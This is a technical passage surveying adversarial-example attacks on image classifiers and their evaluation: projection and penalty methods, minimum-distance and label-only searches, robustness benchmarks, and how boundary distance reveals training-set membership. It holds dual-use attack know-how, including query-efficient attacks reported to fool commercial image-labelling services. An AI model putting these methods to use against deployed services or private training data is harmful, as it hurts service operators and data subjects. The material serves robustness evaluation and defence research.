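PGD can also measure boundary distance if the attacker runs it with several limits. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) did this in *AttackBench* to compare fixed-limit attacks with minimum-distance attacks. Their L∞ search starts at ε = 1/255 and doubles ε until the attack succeeds, then repeatedly halves the interval between the largest limit that failed and the smallest that worked. If an image's boundary distance were 5.1/255, a perfect attack would fail at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 and succeed at 8/255. Six more runs would narrow the distance to within about 0.06/255. The search would therefore take ten runs instead of one. Cinà and colleagues allowed 2,000 passes through the model per image, which left each run about 100 steps.

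### Staying within the pixel range

An image attack must also keep x + δ a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. Under L∞, the two constraints are easy to enforce together because the ball and the pixel range are both boxes, so their overlap is also a box. The algorithm projects exactly onto this overlap by clipping each value of x + δ to the range from max(0, xᵢ − ε) to min(1, xᵢ + ε).

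Under L2, a common shortcut is to shrink δ to length ε and then clip the pixels. The result always satisfies both constraints, because x is a valid image and clipping can only bring a coordinate closer to it. But the shortcut can leave part of the limit unused. For example, suppose again that δ = (−0.9, −1.2) and ε = 1.3. Shrinking gives (−0.78, −1.04), which would put the second coordinate of the image at −0.04, so clipping changes δ to (−0.78, −1), whose length is only 1.27. The nearest point that satisfies both constraints is (−0.83, −1), where the score is −1.49 instead of −1.34.

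The waste matters more under L1 because an attack concentrates its change on a few pixels, which soon reach black or white. The L1 attack of Scionis and colleagues therefore projects exactly onto the overlap of the L1 ball and the pixel range.

### Penalties

A penalty method has no region to stay inside. It adds the distance to the quantity that the algorithm minimises, so that a large perturbation is costly but never forbidden. The best-known attack of this kind is by Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. For L2, it solves

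minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ)

The function g measures how far the attack is from success. Carlini and Wagner aim for a particular wrong label t, and their g is the highest score among the other labels minus the score of t, or zero if t already has the highest score. A larger weight c lets the search accept more distance to make progress towards t. Szegedy and colleagues used a similar sum in 2013, but they put the weight on the distance, so a larger c has the opposite effect in their formula.

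The linear example has an exact solution. Let g equal the score when it is positive and zero otherwise. The best direction is still (−0.6, −0.8), and moving a distance r along it lowers the score from 5 to 5 − 5r. Up to the boundary, the search minimises r² + c(5 − 5r), which has its minimum at r = 2.5c.

With c = 0.1, the search stops at a distance of 0.25, where the score is 3.75 and the label is unchanged. With c = 0.2, it stops at 0.5. With c = 0.4, it reaches the boundary at distance 1. A larger c doesn't move the stopping point any further, because g is zero past the boundary and only the distance term remains.

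Doubling every number in the classifier gives 6x₁ + 8x₂ − 4. The boundary stays in the same place, but the search now stops at r = 5c, so c = 0.1 leads to a distance of 0.5. The same weight therefore produces different distances on two classifiers that give every input the same label. A penalty guarantees no particular distance because the weight only sets how the search trades distance against score, and the resulting distance also depends on how steeply the score changes around that input. The attacker learns the distance only after the search has finished, so to use the attack with a limit ε, they have to measure each result and discard those farther away than ε.

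The weight c also has to be found separately for each input. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to find the smallest c that yields an adversarial example, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger perturbations than necessary. A large c was harmless in the linear example, but in a deep network it makes the first steps follow whichever direction lowers g fastest, and the search can end at a suboptimal solution.

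Their experiments used 20 values of c with 10,000 gradient steps each, for a total of 200,000 steps per image. They report that 1,000 steps usually come close to the final result. The binary search also needs a rule for giving up, and the implementation in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) stops the search when c exceeds an upper bound.

Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of g, and the best produced perturbations about a third as large as the worst. One version used the probability of the target label, which hardly changes in response to small changes near the original image. The search needed a very large c, about a million on average, to move away from that image, and that weight was then far too large for the later steps.

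"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" keeps pixel values valid by a change of variables. The search adjusts an unrestricted number wᵢ for each pixel and computes the pixel value as ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1. The paper also tests two ways of clipping pixels to this range and describes a drawback of each. Clipping after each step disturbs optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, and clipping inside the objective can leave a pixel stuck outside the range, where the gradient is zero. In the paper's tests, this choice mattered less than the choice of g, the term in the objective that pushes the image towards the target label. With the best g and random target labels, the average L2 distance on MNIST was 3.47 with the change of variables, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective.

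An image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so rounding can undo a perturbation that was only just big enough to work. Carlini and Wagner round the result and, if this spoils the attack, adjust one pixel value at a time until it works again.

The L0 norm counts changed pixels, and gradient descent can't minimize this count directly because it doesn't vary smoothly. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack instead runs their L2 attack repeatedly. After each run, it restores the pixels that contributed least to their original values and freezes them, until changing the remaining pixels is no longer enough to change the label.

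A penalty is useful when a small distance is only one of several goals. Some attackers who craft queries for membership inference use a penalty for this reason, as a later section describes.

### Searching for the smallest change

The remaining gradient-based attacks look for the boundary distance directly, without a preset limit or a long search over weights.

DeepFool treats the network as if it were linear. It computes the score and the gradient at the current point, works out where the boundary would be if the gradient were the same everywhere, and moves there. If the label has not changed, it repeats the calculation from the new point. One step is enough for a linear classifier. In the running example, that step is −5 · (3, 4)/25 = (−0.6, −0.8), the exact answer.

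When the boundary is curved, DeepFool usually reaches it quickly, but not at the point nearest to the input. For example, with the score x₁x₂ − 1 and the input (3, 2), the successive points are about (2.23, 0.85), (2.10, 0.50) and (2.09, 0.48). At the last point, the score is practically zero and the distance from the input is 1.77. The nearest boundary point is about (2.79, 0.36), at a distance of 1.65. DeepFool's perturbation is 7% longer than necessary because each step aims for the boundary nearest to the current point rather than to the original input.

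The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) corrects for this. It uses the same linear approximation, but it pulls each new point back towards the original input x and keeps it within the pixel range. When it finds an adversarial example, it moves part of the way back to x and searches from there for a closer one.

Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) combines projection with a limit that changes during the search. After each gradient step, it projects the point onto a ball around x. If the current point is adversarial, FMN shrinks the radius for the next step, and if not, it enlarges it. Suppose the radius in the linear example starts at 1.2 and changes by 10% each time. The best point at that radius has a score of −1, which is adversarial, so the radius shrinks to 1.08. The score there is −0.4, so the radius shrinks again, to 0.97. At that radius the score is 0.14, which is not adversarial, so the radius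 grows. With a constant rate of 10%, the radius would keep crossing the true distance of 1. FMN therefore reduces the rate over the run and records the closest adversarial example so far.

Scionis and colleagues added the same kind of moving radius to Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Their adaptation measures a boundary distance in one run, while the method of Cinà and colleagues takes ten runs.

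A search never underestimates the boundary distance, so running one of these attacks for longer cannot make its estimate worse, as long as the algorithm keeps the closest adversarial point it has found. Cinà and colleagues note that many implementations instead return the last point of the search, which may not be the closest.

### How close do attacks come to the best known distance?

Since nobody knows the true boundary distances of a deep network, researchers compare attacks with each other. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and a smaller selection on four ImageNet models. For each image, they took the shortest distance that any attack found. They gave every attack a score, called optimality, for how close it came to these distances.

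They define the score through areas under curves of accuracy against ε, which the next section explains, but it can be written more simply. Let dᵢ be the distance an attack finds for image i, and dᵢ* the best known distance. Let ε₀ be the largest of the best known distances. Leaving out images that the model mislabels from the start, and counting any dᵢ above ε₀ as ε₀, the score is

optimality = Σ(ε₀ − dᵢ) / Σ(ε₀ − dᵢ*)

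An attack that always matches the best known distance scores 100%, but one that scores 97% may still be well off on individual images. This matters to anyone who wants to use the distance of one particular sample as evidence about that sample. Suppose three images have best known distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, and an attack finds 0.3, 0.5 and 1.2. Its distances are 20% to 50% too long, and it scores 1.2/1.4, or 86%. If we include a fourth image with a best known distance of 5, which the attack matches exactly, the score rises to 97%, although the first three distances are as wrong as before.

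The best attacks on CIFAR-10 scored 98.4% under L0, 93.2% under L1, 92.9% under L2 and 97.6% under L∞. No attack reached 100% in any norm, so each missed some shorter distance that another attack found. The table shows L2 results for six attacks, with one implementation of each. DDN (decoupled direction and norm) is another attack with a moving radius. One of the five models has a defence that makes gradients misleading, and its results appear separately.

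| Attack | Treatment of distance | Undefended model | Misleading gradients | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | Projection, repeated for several ε | 97.9% | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| DDN | Moving radius | 98.0% | 83.2% | 92.9% |
| FMN | Moving radius | 97.5% | 81.2% | 90.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | Penalty | 96.0% | 79.0% | 81.8% |
| FAB | Linear approximation | 96.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |
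| DeepFool | Linear approximation | 67.2% | 0.9% | 40.6% |

On the undefended model, five of the six attacks performed almost equally well. On the model with misleading gradients, the two attacks that use a linear approximation to decide how far to move still changed the label of nearly every image, but the gradients caused them to move much farther than necessary. Someone who ran only FAB would have concluded that this model was extremely robust.

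An attack's implementation can matter as much as the method. Under L1 on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, while the version in one popular software library scored about 26%. The library's version restarts each run five times by default, which used up the allowance of 2,000 passes before the search over ε got far. On ImageNet under L∞, the original scored only 39.1%, while the version in a different library scored 97.0%. Cinà and colleagues observed that these two versions use different losses by default.

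The optimality scores are probably meaningful only for implementations that succeed on nearly every image when distance is unlimited. One implementation of Auto-PGD made a single pass through the undefended model and computed no gradient. Its success rate was 5.2%, about what one would expect from images that the model mislabels without any attack, yet its optimality is reported as 66.2%. By the definition above, an attack that finds nothing should score zero.

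Different attacks do best on different images, so running several and keeping the shortest distance should work better than running any one of them. Scionis and colleagues tried this in July 2026, starting from seven minimum-distance attacks, including their version of Auto-PGD, with optional restarts and targeted runs. An automatic procedure divided the total number of passes among the attacks, always choosing the addition that improved the score most per pass. They used 17 defended models to build the combinations and 13 others to test them.

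The table gives the average optimality on those 13 models. It includes AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, for comparison, though AutoAttack has no L0 version. The L0 and AutoAttack averages are calculated from each model's published results.

| Norm | AutoAttack | Combination, 4,000 passes | Combination, 12,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | – | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| L1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% |
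| L2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| L∞ | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

These numbers are somewhat too favorable to the combinations. The best known distances come from the same pool of attacks, so a combination that includes enough of the pool must approach 100%. AutoAttack reports only success or failure at one limit, so Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten limits per model and interpolate between them. They also acknowledge that a pool containing only gradient-based attacks may miss short distances on models with misleading gradients.

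The results are closer when the attacks are compared at a single limit. At the usual values of ε, the 12,000-pass combinations lowered model accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack did under L2, and 0.6 points more under L1. Under L∞, AutoAttack lowered it by 0.2 points more. An attack designed for a fixed limit is still a good choice for testing only whether a model withstands perturbations of up to 8/255.

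The combinations are more useful for comparing models over a range of distances, partly because they can err only by making a model look stronger than it is. If a new model looks weaker at every distance after 4,000 passes than an older model did after 12,000, more searching cannot make it look stronger, so the tester can reject it and skip the remaining 8,000 passes.

### Searching with labels only

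None of these methods works without gradients. An attacker with label-only access has to find the boundary from the model's labels alone.

Boundary Attack, an early solution, starts from a point that already has a different label, such as random noise or another image, and walks towards the original input x. At each step it proposes a small random move along the boundary and slightly closer to x. If the new point's label still differs from x's, the attack accepts the move. Otherwise it tries another. Its weakness is that each query tests only one random direction, and most random directions are of little use in a space with thousands of dimensions.

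HopSkipJump uses its queries to estimate which way the boundary faces. It repeats three operations, which the linear example can illustrate. Suppose the attacker knows only that x = (1, 1) is positive and (−1, 1) is negative.

1. **Bisect to the boundary.** The attacker queries the midpoint (0, 1), which is positive, then (−0.5, 1), also positive, then (−0.75, 1), which is negative, and so on. The points close in on (−0.67, 1), which is on the boundary at a distance of 1.67 from x.
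2. **Estimate the direction.** From there, the attacker tries small moves in several directions. Moving left or down gives a negative label, and moving right or up gives a positive one. Averaging the moves that led to "negative" and the reverse of those that led to "positive" gives a diagonal direction, (−0.71, −0.71). The correct direction is (−0.6, −0.8), so four queries have come quite close.
3. **Step and bisect again.** The attacker moves one unit in the estimated direction, to (−1.37, 0.29), and bisects between that point and x. The new boundary point is 1.24 away.

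One round has reduced the distance from 1.67 to 1.24, and further rounds would bring it closer to the true value of 1. An attacker who stopped here would overstate the boundary distance by 24%. HopSkipJump is also commonly used for membership inference, where a sample can look farther from the boundary than it is because the attacker ran out of queries.

In *Gradient Structure Estimation under Label-Only Oracles via Spectral Sensitivity*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how far from the original various starting methods first meet the boundary, using a ResNet-50 network and ImageNet photographs. With random Gaussian noise, the average L2 distance was 49.4. Bisection needs only thirteen queries to locate a point on a line of that length to within 0.01. But 49.4 is about sixteen times the customary L2 limit of 3 for ImageNet, and reducing the distance to that limit takes many estimates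 of direction. A photograph has about 150,000 coordinates, so four probes give the attacker almost no information. SignOpt, a related attack, typically tests 200 random directions for each update. At that rate, 5,000 queries allow at most 25 updates.

Newer L∞ attacks search fewer directions. An L∞ perturbation tends to do the most damage when every pixel changes by the full amount, so the attacker only has to choose a plus or a minus for each pixel. RayS starts with all pluses and flips the signs of blocks of pixels, moving from large blocks to smaller ones. It keeps a flip if the boundary is closer in the new direction. In the linear example, flipping the first sign changes the direction from (1, −1) to (−1, −1) and shortens the distance to the boundary from 5 to 0.71. ADBA uses fewer queries because it compares two candidate directions with each other instead of measuring the distance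 along each one precisely, as RayS does.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues show that such sign-flipping searches gradually recover the signs of the gradient, which FGSM uses. By their formula, guessing signs at random would take about 15 trillion tries for an even chance of matching the gradient of a small CIFAR-10 image even weakly (a cosine similarity of 0.1). But an attacker needs only a partial match. The researchers cite earlier experiments in which the correct signs for the top 20–30% of gradient entries were enough to fool a model on more than 70% of images.

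DPAttack improves the starting direction and the choice of blocks. It builds on the finding that ordinary networks are most sensitive to noise at the spatial frequencies where natural images vary most, so it generates noise with the same mix of frequencies as the image under attack. This requires no queries. The sign of the noise at each pixel gives the first direction. Along this direction, the decision boundary was at an average L∞ distance of 0.078, compared with 0.363 for Gaussian noise and 0.518 for the all-plus start of RayS. When DPAttack later flips signs, it groups neighbouring pixels that have the same sign instead of cutting the image into equal blocks.

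The next table shows the success rates on ResNet-50 with an L∞ limit of 0.05. Liu, Zhang and colleagues used 200 images, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

| Queries allowed | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 200 | 17.5% | 51.0% | 71.0% | 75.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

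With 5,000 queries, three attacks found an adversarial example within 0.05 for every image. If all the attacks ran on the same images, every image is within 0.05 of the boundary, and HopSkipJump overstated the distance for 79% of them. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network, the success rates with 1,000 queries were 10.5% for HopSkipJump, 44.5% for RayS and 48.5% for DPAttack. For that network, it is much harder to tell how many of the failures occurred because the image really is far from the boundary.

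Commercial services that label images can be just as vulnerable. At the same limit of 0.05, DPAttack succeeded on 75% to 100% of the images it tried on four such services, averaging about 20 queries per success.

DPAttack stops as soon as its perturbation is within ε, which is all that a bounded search requires, so its low query count does not mean that it has measured a boundary distance. An image whose true distance is 0.01 may be recorded at 0.049. To estimate the distance itself, the attacker would have to keep searching after the first success, which would take more queries.

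## How does the success rate change with the limit?

For a perfect search, the success rate depends only on the boundary distances of the inputs:

success rate at ε = share of inputs whose boundary distance is at most ε

The success rate as a function of the limit ε is the cumulative distribution of the boundary distances. Suppose ten test images have L∞ boundary distances of 0, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 12, 15 and 24, in units of 1/255. The first distance is 0 because the model mislabels the unperturbed image. With a limit of 8/255, six of the ten distances are within the limit, so the success rate is 60%. The remaining 40% is the model's robust accuracy, the share of inputs that it still labels correctly under attack.

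A real search can only overestimate these distances. Suppose it finds 0, 2, 4, 5, 7, 10, 9, 13, 22 and 40 for the same ten images.

| Limit | Perfect search | Real search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 4/255 | 30% | 30% |
| 8/255 | 60% | 50% |
| 16/255 | 90% | 80% |
| 24/255 | 100% | 90% |

The measured success rate can equal the true rate but never exceed it. At a limit of 4/255 the two are equal, even though the search found a distance of 4/255 for the third image, whose true distance is 3/255. A correct success rate therefore doesn't guarantee correct distances for individual images, which a membership inference attack needs.

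*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) criticizes papers for measuring attacks by incompatible criteria, such as the success rate at a fixed limit or the median perturbation size. Both come from the curve of success rate against the limit ε, since the median is the ε at which the success rate reaches 50%. For a perfect search on these images, the median is between 6/255 and 7/255.

The area under the robust accuracy curve is the mean boundary distance, because each image adds a strip one tenth high that ends at its own distance. The area here is 8.3/255 for the perfect search and 11.2/255 for the real one. The optimality score in the previous section compares such areas, and the real search would score 90%. *Evaluating the Evaluators* warns against using the area to compare models that differ in accuracy on unperturbed images, because an image that a model already mislabels adds nothing to the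 area.

### Measured success rates

In May 2026, Liu and colleagues published success rates for their SDM attack and several other attacks over a wide range of limits. They attacked a ResNet-34 network trained on CIFAR-10 to withstand L∞ perturbations of 8/255.

| Limit | Carlini–Wagner | Auto-PGD | SDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ ≤ 4/255 | 32.59% | 31.81% | 33.21% |
| L∞ ≤ 8/255 | 56.28% | 57.28% | 58.79% |
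| L∞ ≤ 12/255 | 77.33% | 79.79% | 80.16% |
| L∞ ≤ 16/255 | 90.89% | 92.93% | 92.63% |
| L∞ ≤ 20/255 | 97.14% | 98.27% | 97.92% |
| L∞ ≤ 24/255 | 99.25% | 99.60% | 99.46% |
| L2 ≤ 0.5 | 37.94% | 36.86% | 38.17% |
| L2 ≤ 1.0 | 70.26% | 71.95% | 72.64% |
| L2 ≤ 1.5 | 89.11% | 93.12% | 92.59% |
| L2 ≤ 2.0 | 94.27% | 98.94% | 98.72% |
| L2 ≤ 2.5 | 94.73% | 99.93% | 99.85% |
| L2 ≤ 3.0 | 94.74% | 99.99% | 99.98% |

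A perturbation of at most 8/255 is enough to get a wrong label for more than half the images, and 24/255 is enough for nearly all of them. The success rate rises by about 26 percentage points between 4/255 and 8/255 and by another 21 between 8/255 and 12/255, so the network doesn't suddenly fail just above the limit it was trained for.

The ranking of the attacks also depends on the limit. In Liu and colleagues' figures, Auto-PGD is ahead of SDM at L∞ limits of 16/255 and above and at L2 limits of 1.5 and above, although they write that SDM is the strongest at every limit. The gaps are small, and at 24/255 all the attacks succeed on more than 99% of images, so they can hardly be distinguished at a limit that large. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) avoided this problem by choosing an L∞ limit for each model at which the best attack reduced its accuracy to roughly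 50%.

The Carlini–Wagner attack, which Liu and colleagues modified to obey a fixed limit, beats Auto-PGD at an L2 limit of 0.5, but its success rate levels off just below 95% as the limit rises. Auto-PGD found adversarial examples within 3.0 for all but 0.01% of the images, so the plateau comes from the search, not the network. Running only the Carlini–Wagner attack would wrongly suggest that about 5% of the images are more than 3.0 from the boundary. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the Carlini–Wagner attack leveled off at 89.03%, while Auto-PGD reached 99.96%.

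Success rates also depend on whether images that the model mislabels without an attack count as successes. Liu and colleagues count them. In their ImageNet tests, a Swin-L network mislabelled 21.38% of unperturbed images, and SDM raised this to 70.31% at 8/255. Among the images that the network had labelled correctly, the success rate was about 62%.

### Checking the search against the curve

Raising the limit keeps every input that was already allowed, so it can never remove an adversarial example. Carlini and colleagues base two tests on this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. An attack's success rate should never fall as the limit grows, and it should reach 100% when the limit is large enough for the attacker to swap in an image of another class. An attack that fails either test is probably broken or misapplied.

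*A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) describes an evaluation that failed both. The developers of AI-Guardian, a defence against adversarial examples, reported that attacks couldn't exceed 30% success with an L∞ limit of 2.0. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so an attack within this limit can replace any image with any other. In several places on their plots, success also fell as the limit rose. The 2023 paper's own attack reached 92% targeted success at a limit of 0.25 and reduced the model's accuracy to zero, which confirms that the developers' low success rates came from weak attacks. A limit of 0.25 is still large, about 64/255, so this result doesn't show how the defence handles much smaller perturbations.

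Some reported distances are impossibly large. Carlini and colleagues note that the median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with another label is less than 9, so no defence that labels those images correctly can have a median boundary distance above 9. This test catches only large errors. On the MNIST network of Madry and colleagues, the Carlini–Wagner attack gave a median L2 distance of 3.24, which passes the test, but the attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* gave a median of 1.15.

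Comparing attacks catches some of these subtler failures. An attack that takes many steps should succeed more often than one that takes a single step, and an attack that uses gradients should succeed more often than one that doesn't. If a gradient-free attack does better, the model's gradients are probably misleading. Carlini and colleagues also recommend counting an image as a success if any of the attacks fooled the model on it. At 8/255, in Liu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, PGD succeeded on 56.55% of the images and Carlini–Wagner on 56.28%. Because they did not succeed on exactly the same images, at least one of them succeeded on 58.12%, more than Auto-PGD did alone.

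An evaluation can pass all these tests and still be wrong. Carlini and colleagues say so themselves, calling their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient.

### Steps and queries as a second limit

Every search also stops after some number of steps or queries. That number determines only how thorough the search is, since the distance limit defines which examples count as successes.

SDM's success rate at 8/255 was 56.87% after 10 steps, 58.34% after 20, 58.65% after 50 and 58.79% after 500. Going from 10 to 20 steps added about 1.5 points, and going from 50 to 500 added 0.14. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether success still rises. They report that gradient-based attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally level off within 100 to 1,000 steps, though one earlier study needed a million. Attacks without gradients often need far more, and more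 than 100,000 queries is not unusual.

However, a search's success rate can level off far below the true curve. HopSkipJump would have passed the doubling test in the label-only experiments of the previous section, even though it failed on most of the images and other attacks succeeded on all of them.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* recommends plotting success against the number of steps as well as against distance. It considers a defence that fails after 100 steps more resistant than one that fails after 10, even if both end at zero accuracy. This makes sense if the attacker has reason to limit the number of steps. Someone who sends queries to a commercial service may have to pay for each one, and the service may notice thousands of nearly identical images. Someone who has the model's weights faces neither obstacle, so the extra 90 steps are hardly a defence against them. Carlini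 and colleagues see few realistic situations in which an attacker could compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.

### The best defended models

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers. It tests each model at a standard limit with AutoAttack and also records any lower accuracy found with a stronger attack. For comparison, it lists an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on ordinary images and 0.0% under attack at an L∞ limit of 8/255.

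The CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson and colleagues is still first on the leaderboard, where *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed it in June 2026. A month later, Bunzel noted in *VanillaBench* (2026) that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. The oldest adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues on the list scores 44.04%. The record is about 30 points higher and has not risen since 2024.

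| Dataset and limit | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Strongest attack behind the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ ≤ 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | Best known |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ ≤ 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | Best known |
| CIFAR-10, L2 ≤ 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | AutoAttack |
| ImageNet, L∞ ≤ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | AutoAttack |

The last two rows, which come from Bunzel, are probably too favourable. Both models use MeanSparse, which adds an operation to an already trained network. On CIFAR-10 under L∞, MeanSparse appeared to raise the robust accuracy of Bartoldson's network to 75.28%. A version of Auto-PGD that replaces troublesome components with smoother ones when computing gradients then lowered this to 73.10%, below the original network's accuracy. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists a similar fall, from 44.78% to 42.25%. The MeanSparse figures for L2 and ImageNet may also fall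 under the same attack.

An attack's success rate is 100% minus the network's robust accuracy. At 8/255, attacks on the best networks succeed for about 26% of CIFAR-10 images and 57% of CIFAR-100 images. Bartoldson and colleagues found that many of the perturbed images no longer show their original class, so some of these successes are not really errors by the network.

### Why a transferred example usually needs more distance

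An attacker who cannot get gradients from the target model can make an adversarial example on another model, the source, and hope it works on the target too. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) measures this transferability as the share of adversarial examples made on the source that the target also mislabels.

Suppose the source has the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 from the earlier linear example, and the target has the score 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 2. Both boundaries are at L2 distance 1 from (1, 1), but in slightly different directions. The smallest perturbation that reaches the source's boundary leads to (0.4, 0.2), where the target's score is still 0.2, so the target's label doesn't change. The attacker has to go about 1.04 in the same direction to reach the target's boundary.

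The less the two models agree, the further the attacker has to move the input. If the target's score were 5x₁, its boundary would again be at distance 1, but the attacker would have to go 1.67 to reach it. For linear models under L2, the required distance is the distance to the target's boundary divided by the cosine of the angle between the two models' weight vectors. With a cosine of 0.1, the perturbation would have to be ten times as long as the shortest one. If the vectors were at right angles, no distance in the attacker's direction would be enough.

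This is why Carlini and colleagues advise making examples that the source model mislabels with high confidence. In the linear example, moving 1.2 instead of 1 lowers the source's score to −1 and the first target's score to −0.76, so the example transfers. A minimum-distance search stops at the source's boundary, so its examples transfer poorly unless the attacker pushes them further. Carlini and colleagues also suggest using a source as similar to the target as possible, or looking for one example that fools several source models. Some membership inference attacks face the same problem when they craft a query on shadow models, and a later section describes how they set the limit for each sample.

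Transfer is in effect another imperfect search of the target, so its success curve cannot rise above the true one either. But it can succeed more often than a direct search that has gone wrong. One defence on RobustBench adds a component to a network whose robust accuracy is 66.56%. AutoAttack measured the modified network's robust accuracy as 71.28%, but adding examples made on the original network reduced this to 64.20%. The component had therefore made the network slightly less robust, although AutoAttack alone had shown an improvement.

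### Is one standard limit enough?

The ranking of two models by robust accuracy can reverse when ε changes. Suppose a second model has boundary distances of 0, 1, 4, 7, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12 on the same ten invented images. At 8/255 its robust accuracy is 60%, compared with 40% for the first model. At 16/255 it is 0%, compared with 10% for the first model.

Rankings of real models also change with the limit. Scionis and colleagues ranked defended models with AutoAttack at a series of limits. Under L2, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places, and under L∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. In one L2 comparison on CIFAR-10, a model trained against L1, L2 and L∞ perturbations had a robust accuracy of 58.9% at the standard limit of 0.5, while a model trained only against L∞ had 70.3%. Their accuracy curves cross beyond that limit, and the area under the first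 model's curve is slightly larger.

The problem seems less serious for L∞ at limits above the standard one. Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models whose L∞ curves crossed there, so most changes in the L∞ ranking probably happen at smaller limits, where accuracy on ordinary images matters more. The undefended network on RobustBench is an extreme case: it is about one point more accurate than Bartoldson's network at ε = 0 and almost 74 points less accurate at 8/255.

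The argument for a standard limit is that two laboratories can compare their models if they use the same limit and the same attack. If developers chose their own ε, they could pick the value at which their model looks best. RobustBench was set up because there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness and it was unclear which defences worked.

Saving computation is a weaker reason to test only one limit than it used to be. In experiments by Scionis and colleagues, AutoAttack needed up to 7,566 passes per image to test a single L2 limit, while their smallest combination of attacks estimated the whole curve with 4,000. AutoAttack needs much less computation on weak models, where it sometimes took fewer than 200 passes.

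Scionis and colleagues propose ranking models by area instead of using the standard limit. They divide the area under a model's curve by the area for an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the most robust model in their pool for that image. This avoids choosing an ε, but it also counts distances at which the original label may no longer be right. In the invented example, the first model has the larger area, 8.3/255 against 7.3/255, mostly because two images are unusually far from the boundary. The second model is still the better choice for someone who cares about perturbations of up to 8/255. Scionis and colleagues advise practitioners to look at the part of the curve relevant to their use.

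The success rate at a standard ε is therefore defensible as the main figure for comparing defences, provided that the paper also publishes the curve. It is much less useful for membership inference. At a limit of 8/255, attacks on images with boundary distances of 9/255 and 24/255 both count as failures, but the difference between those distances may be what distinguishes a member from a non-member.

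## Why can the distance to the decision boundary reveal training data?

The simplest boundary-distance attack classifies a sample as a member if its estimated distance is greater than a threshold τ, which is the same for all samples. A sample that the model already mislabels has distance 0.

The strength of this rule follows from the success curves of the previous section. Let F(ε) be the share of inputs whose boundary distance is at most ε, which is also the success rate of a perfect search with the limit ε. Members and non-members each have their own curve. The attack flags every sample farther away than τ, so

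TPR = 1 − F_members(τ)

FPR = 1 − F_non-members(τ)

and the attacker's advantage is the difference:

TPR − FPR = F_non-members(τ) − F_members(τ)

The advantage is therefore the success rate of an adversarial search with the limit τ on non-members minus its success rate on members. On an equal mix of both, the membership inference attack's accuracy is 1/2 plus half the advantage.

The ten invented test images from the previous section are non-members. Their distances are 0, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 12, 15 and 24, in units of 1/255. Suppose ten of the same model's training images have distances of 3, 5, 7, 9, 10, 11, 13, 16, 19 and 22.

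| Cut-off τ | Members flagged (TPR) | Non-members flagged (FPR) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90% | 10 points |
| 4/255 | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| 8/255 | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| 16/255 | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| 24/255 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

A very large τ gives no advantage because no sample is that far from the decision boundary. At τ = 0, the rule only checks whether the model's label is correct. Choquette-Choo and colleagues call this the gap attack, after the gap between training and test accuracy, which is 10 points here. If the model labelled every sample correctly, the advantage at τ = 0 would also be zero.

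The best threshold τ is where the two curves are farthest apart. That point depends on the model and is unrelated to the customary limits on perturbation distance. Those limits are meant to keep an input's correct label unchanged, which membership inference doesn't require.

The attacker can apply this rule without measuring exact distances, by running a single search bounded at ε = τ and treating its failure as a sign of membership. *Evaluating Membership Inference Through Adversarial Robustness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack of this kind as a "strawman" because it ignores the size of the perturbation.

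Researchers often use the AUC, the area under the curve of TPR against FPR, to compare attacks without choosing τ. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member has a larger distance than a randomly chosen non-member, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the invented example gives 0.67.

If a search overstates every distance by the same factor, the attacker can raise τ by that factor and still flag the same samples. Errors that vary between samples weaken the attack more because they change how the samples rank by distance.

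### The first attacks

The first boundary-distance attacks were designed in 2020 to work without confidence scores. Choquette-Choo and colleagues started from logistic regression, a linear model that turns its score into a confidence between 0 and 1. In this model, confidence rises steadily with distance to the boundary, so an attacker who measures the distance learns as much as one who sees the confidence. The researchers expected something similar to hold for deep networks.

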